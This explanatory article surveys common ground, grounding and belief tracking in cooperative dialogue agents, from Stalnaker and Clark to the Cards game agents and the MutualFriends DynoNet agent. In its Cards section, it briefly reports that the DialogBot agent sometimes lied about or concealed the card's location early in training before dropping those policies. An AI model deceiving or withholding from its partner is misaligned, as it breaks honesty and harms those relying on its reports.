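# Common ground and private information in cooperative dialogue agents

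## What common ground is and what an agent must keep track of

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation all accept, and all take each other to accept, for the purpose of the task at hand. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term in lectures in 1967, and it is now a standard notion in pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. It matters to people who build dialogue agents (programs that converse with a person or another program to get something done) because two parties to a joint task seldom know the same things, and neither can directly inspect what the other knows. Researchers use the term "information asymmetry" for a task set-up that gives the participants different facts, views or skills. They have been building agents to handle such set-ups since the 1990s, at first in simulations and lately with language models.

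Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose a meeting room over the phone. Ana has the guest list and Ben has the building plan. Ana says that nine people are coming. Ben replies that the blue room seats only eight, so they should use the green room on the second floor. Ana asks whether there is a lift, Ben says no, and Ana tells him that one guest uses a wheelchair. Ben says "Ok" and suggests the hall instead.

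In those few seconds each of them has to keep track of:

- the shared goal, which is a room that all nine guests can get into;
- their own facts, and which of these they have already mentioned. Ana's guest list is private information, meaning task-relevant facts that one participant has and the other cannot see directly;
- the partner's facts, which they know only from hints. Ana can tell that Ben has not heard about the wheelchair, because otherwise he would hardly have offered her the second floor;
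- what the two of them have accepted so far: nine guests, no blue room and, by the end, no green room either.

Ana's belief that the green room is upstairs is a first-order belief, a belief about the world or the solution to the task. Her belief that Ben thinks all the guests can climb stairs is a second-order belief, a belief about what her partner believes. She revises both as the call goes on. An agent that revises both kinds of belief after each turn is doing belief tracking.

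### Why sharing a fact is not enough

Two people can know the same thing without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about her visit, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent one email to both of them, each could have mentioned her visit to the other without explaining it.

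So each must also know that the other knows, but even that is not enough. Suppose Ana had emailed Ben the number of guests, and Ben had read the email. Both know that nine people are coming, but Ana cannot tell whether Ben has read it, so she will probably repeat the number. Now suppose that Ben's mail program sends her a read receipt without his knowledge. Ana now knows that Ben knows, but Ben does not know that she does, so he will expect her to be puzzled if he rules out the blue room without giving a reason. If Ben then discovers the receipt setting on his own, Ana does not know that he has discovered it, so a gap remains one level higher, and the same happens with each further discovery of this kind.

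Theorists close the gaps by requiring every level at once. If E*p* stands for "everyone in the group believes *p*", then *p* is a mutual belief when E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and so on are all true, without end. That definition excludes all the email cases, but people would have to keep track of a great many beliefs. With *n* people, the *k*-th level contains *n* to the power *k* propositions about who believes what about whom. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calculates that the first four levels total 30 propositions for two people, 120 for three and more than 11,000 for ten. People don't work through such a list before meeting a friend at a museum, and the encyclopedia concludes that the infinite version is impossible as an account of mental processes.

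The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disputes this objection, at least where it rests on the time that checking would take. People need not verify the levels one by one, and one short formula can express the whole infinite series. It is still doubtful whether anyone really *has* infinitely many beliefs. A program can represent all the levels with a single mark, "common", next to a fact. The mark takes almost no storage, but determining whether it belongs there is much harder.

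There are two well-known ways to stop the regress. The first is to limit the number of levels. The philosophers Kent Bach and Robert Harnish defined mutual belief with only three levels, and a program can likewise cut off nested beliefs at a fixed depth. The second, from David Lewis's 1969 book on convention, starts from the event, or basis, that made the fact common. In the story, the basis is the phone call in which Ana says "nine" and Ben answers. Lewis set three conditions. Ana and Ben must both have reason to believe that the call took place. The call must give each of them reason to believe that they both have that reason. It must also give each of them reason to believe that nine people are coming. With some assumptions about how the two reason, all the higher levels follow, so nobody has to store them.

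(The levels that follow are levels of *reasons* to believe, though, and having a reason to believe something is different from believing it. Ben had every reason to know how many guests were coming even if he was watching a pigeon at the time.)

People also take some things for granted in conversation without believing them. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher, and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier. He can correct her, or he can let it pass, since the drink only served to point the man out. If he lets it pass, they go on talking as though it were a martini. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who gives this example in *Common Ground* (2002), therefore defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some reason. A proposition is common ground when all the participants accept it for the purpose of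 the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. This definition suits agents with a task, because two of them can settle on "try the hall first" while neither is sure that the hall is free.

Stalnaker calls a conversation's context defective when the participants take different things for granted, and he points out that none of them may notice. He also shows that in the simple case, where common ground is mutual belief among ideal reasoners, a proposition is common ground exactly when each participant believes that it is. So if two such agents each keep a list of what they take to be common ground, their actual common ground is the overlap of the lists. If an entry appears on only one list, the agent keeping that list is wrong to believe that the entry is common ground.

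### How a statement gets accepted

Most theories of discourse before 1989 let a speaker add to the common ground simply by uttering the right sentence. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer thought this left out most of the work. In their model, set out by Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, a contribution has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance. The partner then gives evidence of having understood it, or shows that something went wrong, and the two of them sort it out. This is grounding: the process by which speakers make sure that an utterance has been understood and accepted. (AI researchers also use "grounding" for the linking of words to objects, which is a different subject.)

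Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give an example from a recorded conversation. A man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says, "Have a car?", he says yeah, and only then does she answer no. On Clark and Brennan's account, the man had only tried to ask his question when he finished the sentence, and it took her query and his reply to complete it. On the older account, he had already asked it by then. Clark and Brennan say the two were trying to reach a mutual belief that she had understood him "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and this criterion is fairly low for a question about a car.

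A partner may have failed to notice the utterance, or noticed it without hearing the words, or heard the words without grasping what the speaker meant. The reply usually gives away which. "Pardon?" asks for the whole thing again, whereas repeating a single name with a question mark asks about that one person. When the partner does understand, the evidence comes in five kinds, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest:

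1. continued attention;
2. starting on a relevant next turn, such as the answer to a question;
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh";
4. a demonstration of what the partner took the speaker to mean, such as a paraphrase;
5. a word-for-word repetition of all or part of what the speaker said.

This order is only rough. Repeating a telephone number back is the best evidence that it was heard correctly. But a partner, especially a program, can repeat a sentence without understanding it, so a paraphrase is probably better evidence when the meaning is in doubt.

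The next turn in a conversation can expose a misunderstanding that neither speaker suspected. In one of the conversations that Clark and Schaefer analyse, someone asks who evaluates a property, and their partner answers that the surveyor does. "No," the asker replies, "I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The answer was relevant and sincere, but it answered a different question. The asker could correct the misunderstanding only because the answer showed how the partner had understood the question, which a plain "mm" would not have done.

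If every utterance needs accepting, then presumably "uh huh" does too, which creates a second regress. Clark and Schaefer's solution is that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. For example, one speaker reads out a book number, "F six two". The second speaker repeats it, the first acknowledges the repetition with "yes", and the second ends the exchange by moving on to the next turn, "thanks very much".

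Giving evidence of understanding also takes effort. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, since a wrong digit would have wasted the call. The effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan observe that an "okay" that fits easily between spoken words is harder to place in typed chat, where it may arrive late or interrupt the other typist. People typing also cannot see each other nod. Agents that communicate by text have the same limits, so they must either send a message to signal acceptance or infer the partner's acceptance from what the partner does next. Jokinen and Traum's lecture course, *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (2026), describes this as a trade-off between maximizing mutual understanding and minimizing the effort of reaching it.

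### What a user wants and what everybody accepts

Much of the engineering work on dialogue has gone into a related problem, dialogue state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date representation of what a user wants. A restaurant-booking program, for instance, might have slots for the cuisine, price and time, which it fills or changes as the user talks. By design, only the user has wishes, and the program serves them.

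Ana and Ben would not fit into those slots, because neither is the other's customer. Each holds facts that the other needs, and the question at each turn is which of those facts have become safe to rely on. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai et al., 2024) explicitly separates the two problems. It defines common ground tracking as identifying the task-relevant propositions that all participants accept as true, and updating that set as the dialogue proceeds. It uses one record for the whole group, divided into open questions, propositions with some evidence behind them, and accepted facts.

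The middle category is important and easy to overlook. When Ben proposes the green room, both of them have heard the proposal, but it has not been accepted. A tracker that records everything said as agreed would wrongly have booked the room.

### A state of mind or a public record

A deeper disagreement concerns what such a tracker should track. On one view, common ground consists of mental states. Each participant has private beliefs about what both accept, these beliefs may differ, and an agent has to estimate its partner's. Designers who take this view often give the agent a theory-of-mind model, a component that explicitly estimates a partner's beliefs, knowledge or intentions.

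Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, annotated telephone calls between friends and relatives. They recorded common ground separately for each speaker because the two versions diverged in some calls. One of their examples shows why it is not enough to know what both people believe. A asks B whether B has been leading "the life of Reilly", meaning an easy life. B knows that the answer is no and can tell from the question that A thinks it possible. B therefore knows what both of them believe, but the matter is not yet common ground because A does not know what B believes, and B knows this. Both speakers reject the idea and add its opposite to the common ground only when B says, "No. Not really."

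On the other view, common ground consists of commitments that people make to each other by talking. Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. If Barney says "mhm", both are now committed to that claim and can hold each other to it. If he says "are you sure?", he accepts that Fred is committed but declines to commit himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this view from the principle that a person can be committed to a partner only if the partner accepts that the person is committed. It follows that when two people are committed to each other on the same point, they are also committed to being so committed, and so on without end. This regress is harmless because people can be committed to things they never think about, just as those who sign a contract never think about all of its endless consequences.

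The two views can disagree because mutual belief and mutual commitment can each occur without the other. A liar is committed to something without believing it. A driver who asks a traffic officer whether they could "settle this right now" makes the offer of a bribe obvious to both of them without committing to anything. The encyclopedia describes such cases as exceptions and suggests that mutual belief and mutual commitment normally go together, though it says the argument needs more work.

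İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, favor treating common ground as a public record for agents built on language models. In their example, one agent says "Schedule it for 2 PM" and another replies "Confirmed". The exchange looks successful but fails because the two agents wrongly presumed a common time zone. They propose storing private memory apart from shared commitments, adding information to the shared part only after one agent has presented it and the others have accepted it, and making requests for clarification one of the actions an agent can plan. They argue for this design in a position paper and do not test it.

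Their own example, in which two agents agree to meet at "2 PM" but assume different time zones, also suggests that a record alone would fall short. Both agents could keep accurate records showing that "2 PM" was proposed and confirmed, and they would still miss the meeting. For the time zone to come up, one of them has to suspect that its partner reads "2 PM" differently, which is a second-order belief. An agent will therefore probably need both a record of what the two have settled and some estimate of what its partner believes, so that it can notice when they have only seemed to agree.

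### How much an "ok" is worth

The difference shows up in something as small as an acknowledgement. The following example is illustrative, with invented numbers. Ana has just told Ben about the wheelchair, and she puts the chance that he took it up at 0.8. If he did, he will say "ok" with probability 0.95. If he did not (he was reading the floor plan, say), he will still say "ok" with probability 0.4, because people do. Bayes' rule gives her new estimate after an "ok":

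0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 0.90

Suppose Ben instead says, "So nothing upstairs, then." He would give a correct restatement like this with probability 0.7 if he had understood, and 0.02 if he had not. The same calculation now gives a probability of 0.56 / 0.564, or about 0.99, that he understood.

| What Ana hears | Probability if Ben took it up | Probability if he did not | Ana's estimate afterwards |
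|---|---|---|---|
| "Ok" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| No "ok" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A correct restatement | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| No correct restatement | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The strength of the evidence from a reply depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. An "ok" is only about 2.4 times as likely from a Ben who understood as from a Ben who did not, while the restatement is 35 times as likely. An "ok" adds little because Ana expected it, but its absence should worry her a good deal (second row). Four independent "ok"s would also raise her probability that Ben understood to about 0.99, but Ben's are not independent, and if he says "ok" out of habit, the fourth adds no evidence beyond the first.

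A public record that enters "accepted" after either reply loses this difference. A record can keep it by using degrees of groundedness like those Jokinen and Traum list, which grade material that a partner has acknowledged separately from material that a partner has repeated back. Whether 0.90 is high enough depends on the purpose. It is enough for a remark about the coffee, but here it leaves a one in ten chance that a guest arrives at the foot of a staircase.

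### Three ways to score an agent

The obvious measure is task success, or whether the pair ended up with a room that works. It is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it can mislead in both directions. Ana and Ben might have chosen the hall because it came first in Ben's list, or they might have understood each other perfectly and found every room taken. İnan and colleagues object that evaluations based only on task completion miss whether the agents established a mutual understanding.

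A second measure is the accuracy of the belief estimate, which compares what an agent thinks its partner believes, or what it thinks everyone has accepted, with some reference. When both are sets of propositions, Khebour and colleagues use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of propositions the sets share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a group has accepted four facts and a tracker lists five, three of them correct, the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. The reference usually comes from human annotators, who do not always agree about what two speakers have accepted, so some of an agent's apparent errors may be disputes about the right answer. Markowska and colleagues' four annotators reached an agreement of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

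Finally, researchers can ask the partners how helpful, competent or natural they found the agent. An agent that demanded a restatement after every sentence might score very well on accuracy but infuriate its partners, and only a rating would reveal this. However, ratings can be high even when the agent has understood little, because a partner may be very pleased with an agent that says "ok" at the right moments.

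## Simulated agents that plan over each other's beliefs

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) works out what a shared goal consists of, which researchers needed to know before they could program agents to pursue one. It uses the case of two people driving home in convoy, where A leads and B follows until he recognises the way. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows that the other intends this.

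### What a shared goal adds to two private ones

Levesque and colleagues argue that these two individual intentions will not keep the convoy together. If A realises that he has no idea where B lives, he can no longer lead B home, so he rationally drops the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also fail when both drivers keep their intentions. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. If B foresees this, he may not dare to pull over. As long as either driver could make a private discovery, each has to wonder how the other will interpret his behaviour, and the regress from the email examples returns.

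An obvious repair is to treat the pair as one agent, which keeps its goal until there is mutual belief that the goal is achieved or impossible. This fails too. When A alone discovers that the goal is impossible, he has to give it up, but the pair does not yet know that it should. The final definition therefore allows for a member who has found something out and has not yet told the other. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal *p* when:

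- they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true;
- they mutually believe that both of them want it to become true;
- they go on mutually believing that each has *p* as at least a "weak goal", until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it has lapsed.

An agent has a weak goal if it still wants *p*, or if it has privately concluded that *p* is achieved or impossible and wants to make that conclusion mutually believed. A joint intention is a joint commitment by agents to do something together while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it.

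Unlike two private intentions, a joint commitment includes a duty to inform the partner. Levesque and colleagues prove that when one agent privately learns that the goal is achieved or hopeless, its commitment to the goal becomes a commitment to let the partner know. So B has to signal when he recognises his street, and until he does, A can assume that B is still following. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) describes agents as accepting some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings. The proof assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, which is a large assumption for two cars without radios. The definition also rules out a joint commitment if either party is suspicious of the other's goals, whatever the other party thinks.

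Levesque and colleagues used the convoy example partly to argue against SharedPlans, a rival account that Grosz and Sidner had introduced in *Plans for Discourse* to explain how conversations serve joint activities. SharedPlans built a joint plan out of individual intentions and mutual beliefs. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, kept that approach but conceded that the original had left out an agent's commitment to the success of its partner's actions. In their example, Kate and Dan cook dinner together. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert jointly. Their plan needs mutual belief about the recipe for the whole dinner (who makes what, and when), a plan for each part, and two kinds of intention. Kate *intends to* make the appetizer, so she has to work out how. Dan *intends that* she be able to make it. He need not plan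 her cooking, but he should leave her the pan she needs and tell her if he sees a conflict.

Dan also doesn't need to know Kate's recipe. In a complete plan, the two mutually believe that there is *some* recipe that Kate has and can carry out, but for the dessert both must know the details. SharedPlans specifies which private information can stay private, which the convoy definition leaves open. Both theories build the shared goal from the attitudes of individuals, so they disagree more about which commitments to write down than about whether groups have minds. Grosz and Kraus offer theirs as a specification for designers and say that it shouldn't be expected to run directly, for example in a theorem prover. Neither work tests an agent.

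### Three kinds of belief

A working agent also needs somewhere to put its beliefs about beliefs. In 1995 Taylor, in *Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues*, proposed that a cooperative agent can manage with three kinds:

1. what it believes about the task;
2. what it believes that its partner believes about the task;
3. a "residual mutual belief", a single entry that covers every deeper level.

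If an agent holds a fact in all three ways, it takes the fact to be mutually believed.

The third, residual entry works only if all the levels of belief it stands for agree. A cooperative speaker wants the partner to recognise the speaker's actual plan, so the deeper beliefs have the same content as the shallower ones. People mostly need deep nesting to deceive, or to catch a deceiver. A swindler, for example, wants the victim to recognise a plan that differs from the real one, and so has to keep track of the real plan, the apparent plan and the victim's view of both. Taylor therefore bars designers from writing rules that tie one agent's belief arbitrarily to another's, such as "if A believes X, then B believes Y". When an agent finds evidence that the deeper levels disagree, the residual entry becomes undefined.

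Honest partners can reach that point too. In the example of Ana's email with the secret read receipt, Ben believes that Ana believes nine people are coming, because she wrote it, but he does not believe that she believes he knows. These two levels conflict, and both fall under the residual entry. Taylor defends this limitation on the grounds that people in cooperative settings seem to share it and avoid remarks that depend on such beliefs.

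He illustrates the scheme with the Map Task, in which Doris guides Fred along a route that only her map shows. Each assumes by default that the landmarks on their own map are also on the other's. Doris says that the first part of the route goes left of the palm beach, which is not on Fred's map. Fred's program records that Doris knows where the first part runs and, by default, that she expects him to know. When Fred says something that shows he has not understood, the program withdraws the default entry. If Doris then describes the palm beach by reference to a swamp that is on Fred's map, the program can restore the entry on stronger evidence. Because partners learn things, newer evidence about their beliefs overrides older evidence.

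A hand-built version of this model ran fast enough for live dialogue, Taylor reports, whereas following a whole dialogue with a theorem prover in the unrestricted logic took prohibitively long. He was still building the program that would generate such models automatically from a description of the task, and he gives no measurements of whether they made agents better partners. Automatic generation would have been useful. Mannekote (2023), in *Towards a Neural Era in Dialogue Management for Collaboration*, notes that most approaches before neural networks needed manual work for each new domain. (Symbolic records of what a partner knows come back in the Traveling Adventurers agents.)

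### When it pays to repeat what the partner knows

People often tell a conversation partner things the partner already knows, which an agent that tracks its partner's knowledge could avoid doing. Walker reports in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* that, in 55 conversations from a radio show about personal finance, about 12% of utterances restated something the conversation had already established or implied. She suspected that the speakers had good reasons. For example, someone who suggests walking along Walnut Street might add "It's shorter", even to a colleague who knows this, so that the colleague considers it when deciding.

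To test this, Walker built Design-World, an early-1990s simulation in which two agents agree on how to furnish a two-room house. Each agent owns 12 pieces of furniture, each room takes four, and each piece is worth between 10 and 56 points. Both agents know all the values from the start. They take turns proposing a piece, and if the partner knows of a better one, it rejects the proposal and suggests the better piece.

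The program stores facts along a random path through a three-dimensional memory, and an agent can retrieve and use only facts within a fixed distance of its current position. Recent and often-repeated facts are more likely to be within this distance. Walker compared small, medium and large distances, running 200 dialogues for each combination of distance and strategy. A pair's score was the value of its plan minus penalties for its messages, inferences and memory retrievals, and she tried several sizes for these penalties.

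The baseline agents stated only their proposals. Walker compared them with pairs that also stated the value of each proposed piece, pairs that reminded each other of an earlier placement when a new piece would match its colour, and pairs in which one agent remarked, after a piece was placed, that it was now used up. The table compares the results of these three kinds of pair with the baseline.

| Task | Fact restated | Costs | Low memory | Middle | High |
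|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary furnishing | Value of the piece | None | Same | Same | Same |
| Ordinary furnishing | Value of the piece | High for retrieval | Same | Better | Same |
| Ordinary furnishing | Value of the piece | High for messages | Worse | Same | Worse |
| Agents must share reasons | Value of the piece | None | Better | Better | Better |
| Agents must share reasons | Value of the piece | High for messages | Better | Better | Worse |
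| Match colours within a room | Earlier placement | None | Better | Same | Same |
| Match colours across rooms | Earlier placement | None, or high for messages | Better | Better | Better |
| Ordinary furnishing | Piece is used up | None | Worse | Same | Better |
| One mistake ruins the plan | Piece is used up | None | Same | Better | Better |

("Same" means no statistically significant difference. Walker's discussion also counts the low-memory result in the last row as an improvement, but it falls just short of her own threshold.)

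Contrary to Walker's expectation, forgetful agents did not gain most from reminders in the ordinary task, because a reminder takes up room in memory. An agent that can recall very little does better to remember which other pieces it owns than to hear again what the green rug is worth. When the agents had to agree on their reasons for each choice, stating the value helped at every memory setting. It still helped agents with low and middling memory when each message took 10 points off the score, as much as the least valuable piece of furniture was worth.

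The agents with the best memories produced the oddest results. They could recall every old record of owning a piece, and these sometimes outweighed the record that they had already used it. Hearing that the green rug was gone kept them from planning to use it twice. Reminders also helped them match colours across rooms, where two agents scored only if they noticed the same match. With good memory, each agent saw several possible matches, which were not always the same as its partner's. The reminder added no new fact, but the partner could tell from it which inference the speaker had in mind.

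However, none of these agents judged what its partner could recall at that moment. Agents that stated values did so every time, as if the partner had always forgotten them, while the baseline agents behaved as if the partner never forgot. The simulation therefore shows when repetition is worthwhile for agents with this kind of memory, but not that an agent can tell when to repeat itself.

### The Cards game

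The next step was to let an agent calculate whether a message is worth sending. Vogel, Bodoia and colleagues (2013), in *Emergence of Gricean Maxims from Multi-Agent Decision Theory*, did this for a simplified version of the Cards game, in which pairs of people explore a maze and coordinate by text chat. In the simplified game, two agents must both end up on the square with the ace of spades. Each agent knows its own location but not its partner's, and can see the card only when standing on it.

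They model the game as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to Dec-POMDP. It has these parts:

- a set of states *S*, here the possible positions of the players and the card;
- a set of actions *A*, from which each agent chooses its own;
- transition probabilities *T*, which give the chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- observations *O* and their probabilities Ω, with each agent receiving its own observation;
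- a reward *R* that both agents share, large when both are on the card and slightly negative otherwise;
- an initial belief *b*₀ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Partially observable" means that no agent sees the true state. An agent instead keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state. With only one agent the model is an ordinary POMDP, and that is how the simpler of the two Cards agents, ListenerBot, sees the world. After taking action *a*, observing *o* and hearing message σ, it computes a new belief by Bayes' rule:

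*b*′(*s*′) = Ω(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Pr(σ | *s*′) × Σₛ *T*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) *b*(*s*) / *N*

The sum on the right predicts where things will be after the action. The two factors before it raise the probability of states that fit what the agent saw and heard, so the agent uses messages much as it uses observations. *N* rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. To give the messages meanings, Vogel and colleagues counted where players in the human games were standing when they described their position as, say, "top right", and turned these counts into probabilities.

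ListenerBot can take advice but cannot speak. The other agent, DialogBot, can say "top", "bottom", "left", "right" or "middle", and to decide whether to speak, it needs to predict what its partner will do with the information. So it works with pairs of states (*s*, *s̄*), where *s* describes the world and *s̄* describes the world as its partner takes it to be. A message changes *s̄* but not *s*. These pairs represent second-order belief in a form that a planning program can use, but planning with them takes a lot of computation. The board has 231 squares, so the positions of two players and a card already give 231³, or 12,326,391, states. Vogel and colleagues grouped the squares into 16 regions that people describe in similar ways. ListenerBot tracks its own region and the card's, which makes 256 states, and DialogBot's pairs make 256², or 65,536.

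Even that is a drastic simplification. To act optimally, an agent would have to consider every sequence of actions and observations that its partner might have had. With two possible observations per move, there are over a million observation sequences after 20 moves. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. DialogBot takes three shortcuts:

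1. It assumes that its partner is a ListenerBot, which does not model *it*. This ends the regress after one level.
2. It replaces the partner's many possible beliefs with one average.
3. It predicts the partner's moves as though the partner were certain of the state.

Vogel and colleagues tried each pairing from 500 random starting positions and counted a success when both agents reached the card within 50 moves.

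| Pair | Success | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ListenerBots | 84.4% | 19.8 |
| One of each | 87.2% | 17.5 |
| Two DialogBots | 90.6% | 16.6 |

Two DialogBots failed 47 times, compared with 78 times for two ListenerBots. The mixed pair achieved a little under half of the gain in success, which makes sense because the ListenerBot found the card first about half the time and could not tell its partner.

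It is hard to tell how much of this comes from modelling the partner. Two ListenerBots play in silence, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of speaking from the effect of DialogBot's partner model. An agent that simply announced the card whenever it found it, without considering its partner's beliefs, might have done just as well, and Vogel and colleagues did not test one. However, the way DialogBot learned to talk is evidence that the partner model has some effect. Nobody programmed it to be truthful or helpful. Early in training it sometimes lied about the card or kept quiet about it, but it abandoned these policies because they left the partner worse off. When it found the card in the lower left corner, for which it had no single expression, it alternated between "left" and "bottom".

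The agents still say very little to each other. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (2018) describes the set-up as a restricted game in which the agents communicate only once, when the first to find the card shares its location.

### What a message is worth

A smaller game with invented numbers shows the calculation. A card is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and A has searched two of them and found nothing. B doesn't know this, so he is equally likely to find the card in the first, second, third or fourth room he tries, and he searches (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 rooms on average. If A tells him, his belief update sets the probability of each empty room to zero and raises each of the others to 1/2. He then searches (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 rooms on average. The message saves B one search on average, so A should send it if doing so takes less effort than searching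 one room.

If A estimates that B took up the message with probability 0.8, repeating it helps only in the remaining cases, so a repetition that gets through is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 of a search on average. An "ok" from B that raised A's estimate to 0.9, as Ben's did for Ana, would reduce this value to 0.1.

DialogBot's averaging can hide this value. A's average picture of B's belief gives each empty room 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 and each remaining room 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.45. But B knows about either both empty rooms or neither, so B cannot hold this average belief. If A treated the average as B's actual belief, it would expect B to try the two likelier rooms first and finish in 1.5 searches on average, and repeating the message would look pointless. DialogBot's third shortcut, which is to imagine a partner who is certain of one location drawn from the average, happens to reduce the error. With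 it, A would expect B to start in an empty room one time in ten. That is correct for the first move, since a B who missed the message (probability 0.2) starts in an empty room half the time.

In the actual experiment, DialogBot never had to decide whether to repeat a message for this reason, because its model assumes that every message is received and understood. It alternated "left" and "bottom" to make up for its small vocabulary, not to check that its partner had understood. It could also only use messages to describe where something was, so it could not have told B which rooms were empty.

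### One more level

To understand a speaker, a listener sometimes has to consider why the speaker chose particular words. *Implicatures and Nested Beliefs in Approximate Decentralized-POMDPs* (Vogel, Potts and Jurafsky, 2013) describes a game in which a speaker must identify one of three faces with a single word. The first face has only a moustache, the second has a moustache and glasses, and the third has glasses and a hat. A literal listener who hears "glasses" has to guess between the second and third faces. A listener who models the speaker can infer that a speaker who meant the third face would have said "hat", so "glasses" must mean the second. By the same reasoning, "moustache" must mean the first. If the speaker always picks the best word, the literal listener is right two-thirds of the time on average, while the listener who models the speaker is always right.

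With another layer of belief, each state the listener tracks becomes a triple of the true state, the speaker's belief about it, and the speaker's belief about the listener's belief. Vogel and colleagues warn that their approximations can cause problems when beliefs are deeply nested.

Vogel and colleagues also tried a simpler version on the Cards board, with a listener that models a literal speaker. Hearing "top", this listener reasons that someone in the top right corner would have said "top right", and so rules out the corners. Going by the entropy figures they report, the literal meaning of "top" is about as vague as a choice among 100 equally likely squares, and the listener's reasoning cuts this to about 11. They compared the result with the places people meant when they used the word on its own, and judged that the model had inferred the human meaning, "albeit in an idealized manner".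 People also use "top" more narrowly than its literal meaning, but their usage still leaves about 53 squares. For "middle", the model narrows about 143 squares to 5, while people's usage leaves about 71. An agent that relied on the model's interpretation would often search the wrong squares, and the experiment did not measure whether the extra reasoning helped a pair find the card.

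## MutualFriends: finding the one friend two lists share

The agents in the Cards game had only five words and could use them only to say where something was. *Learning Symmetric Collaborative Dialogue Agents with Dynamic Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (He, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes MutualFriends, a game in which people and programs chat in ordinary typed English. Each of two players gets a private list of friends, with a few facts about each one. Exactly one friend appears on both lists. The players chat to find out who it is, and they succeed when both select that friend.

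Each list has 5 to 12 friends, described by three or four of seven possible attributes: name, school, major, company, hobby, preferred time of day, and indoor or outdoor preference. A program fills in the lists at random and varies how evenly the values are spread. For example, every friend may work for a different company in one game, while most may work for Google in the next.

To collect human dialogues, He and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each pair had five minutes, and each worker earned 35 cents if the pair succeeded. The instructions prohibited brute force, such as reading out every value on the list, and the interface allowed only one selection every ten seconds to discourage guessing. In 13.5 hours the workers produced 11,157 dialogues, of which 9,041 ended in success. The average dialogue lasted 91 seconds and contained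 about 11 messages of five words each. Most failures happened because someone left early.

Players tended to start with an attribute that has few different values, or one where most friends share the same value. Suppose all of Ben's friends prefer mornings, and only one of Ana's does. If Ben opens with "all my friends like mornings", Ana can identify the mutual friend after one message. Players also shared information indirectly. Someone who asks "do you have anyone who went to columbia?" probably has friends from Columbia, and a program that treats the question as only a request for information misses that hint. About 30% of the messages were out of order, with answers arriving after the conversation had moved on, a difficulty with typed chat that Clark and Brennan had described.

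### A graph that stores what was said

DynoNet (Dynamic Knowledge Graph Network), the agent that He and colleagues trained on these dialogues, chooses each message in four steps.

DynoNet turns its own list into a graph with one node for each friend, attribute and value. Labelled links connect the nodes, so the node for Jessica's row has a "school" link to the node for Columbia. If either player mentions a value that is not on DynoNet's list, DynoNet adds a node for it.

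**The mention vector.** Every node carries a list of numbers that summarises the messages in which it came up. When message *t* mentions node *v*, the program updates that node's vector *M*:

*M*ₜ(*v*) = λ *M*ₜ₋₁(*v*) + (1 − λ) *u*ₜ

Here *u*ₜ is a numerical summary of the new message, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small trained function computes each time. If λ is 0.3, the new vector is 30% old context and 70% new message. Nodes that the message does not mention keep their old vectors. The summary *u*ₜ has two halves, one for the agent's own messages and one for the partner's, and the program fills in only the speaker's half. A reply like "nope" mentions no value, so the program applies it to the values in the previous message.

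**Message passing.** After a question about Columbia, the agent should attend to its own friends who went there, and not only to the word "Columbia". The program therefore lets each node collect information from its neighbours:

*V*ᵏ(*v*) = max over neighbours *v*′ of tanh(*W* [*V*ᵏ⁻¹(*v*′), *R*])

*V*⁰ contains the mention vector and some simple features, such as how many links the node has. *R* encodes the type of link, *W* is a table of trained weights, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The first round passes information from Columbia to the rows for Jessica and Josh. The second passes it on to their names, majors and employers, which are likely to come up next. DynoNet does two rounds and keeps the results of every stage.

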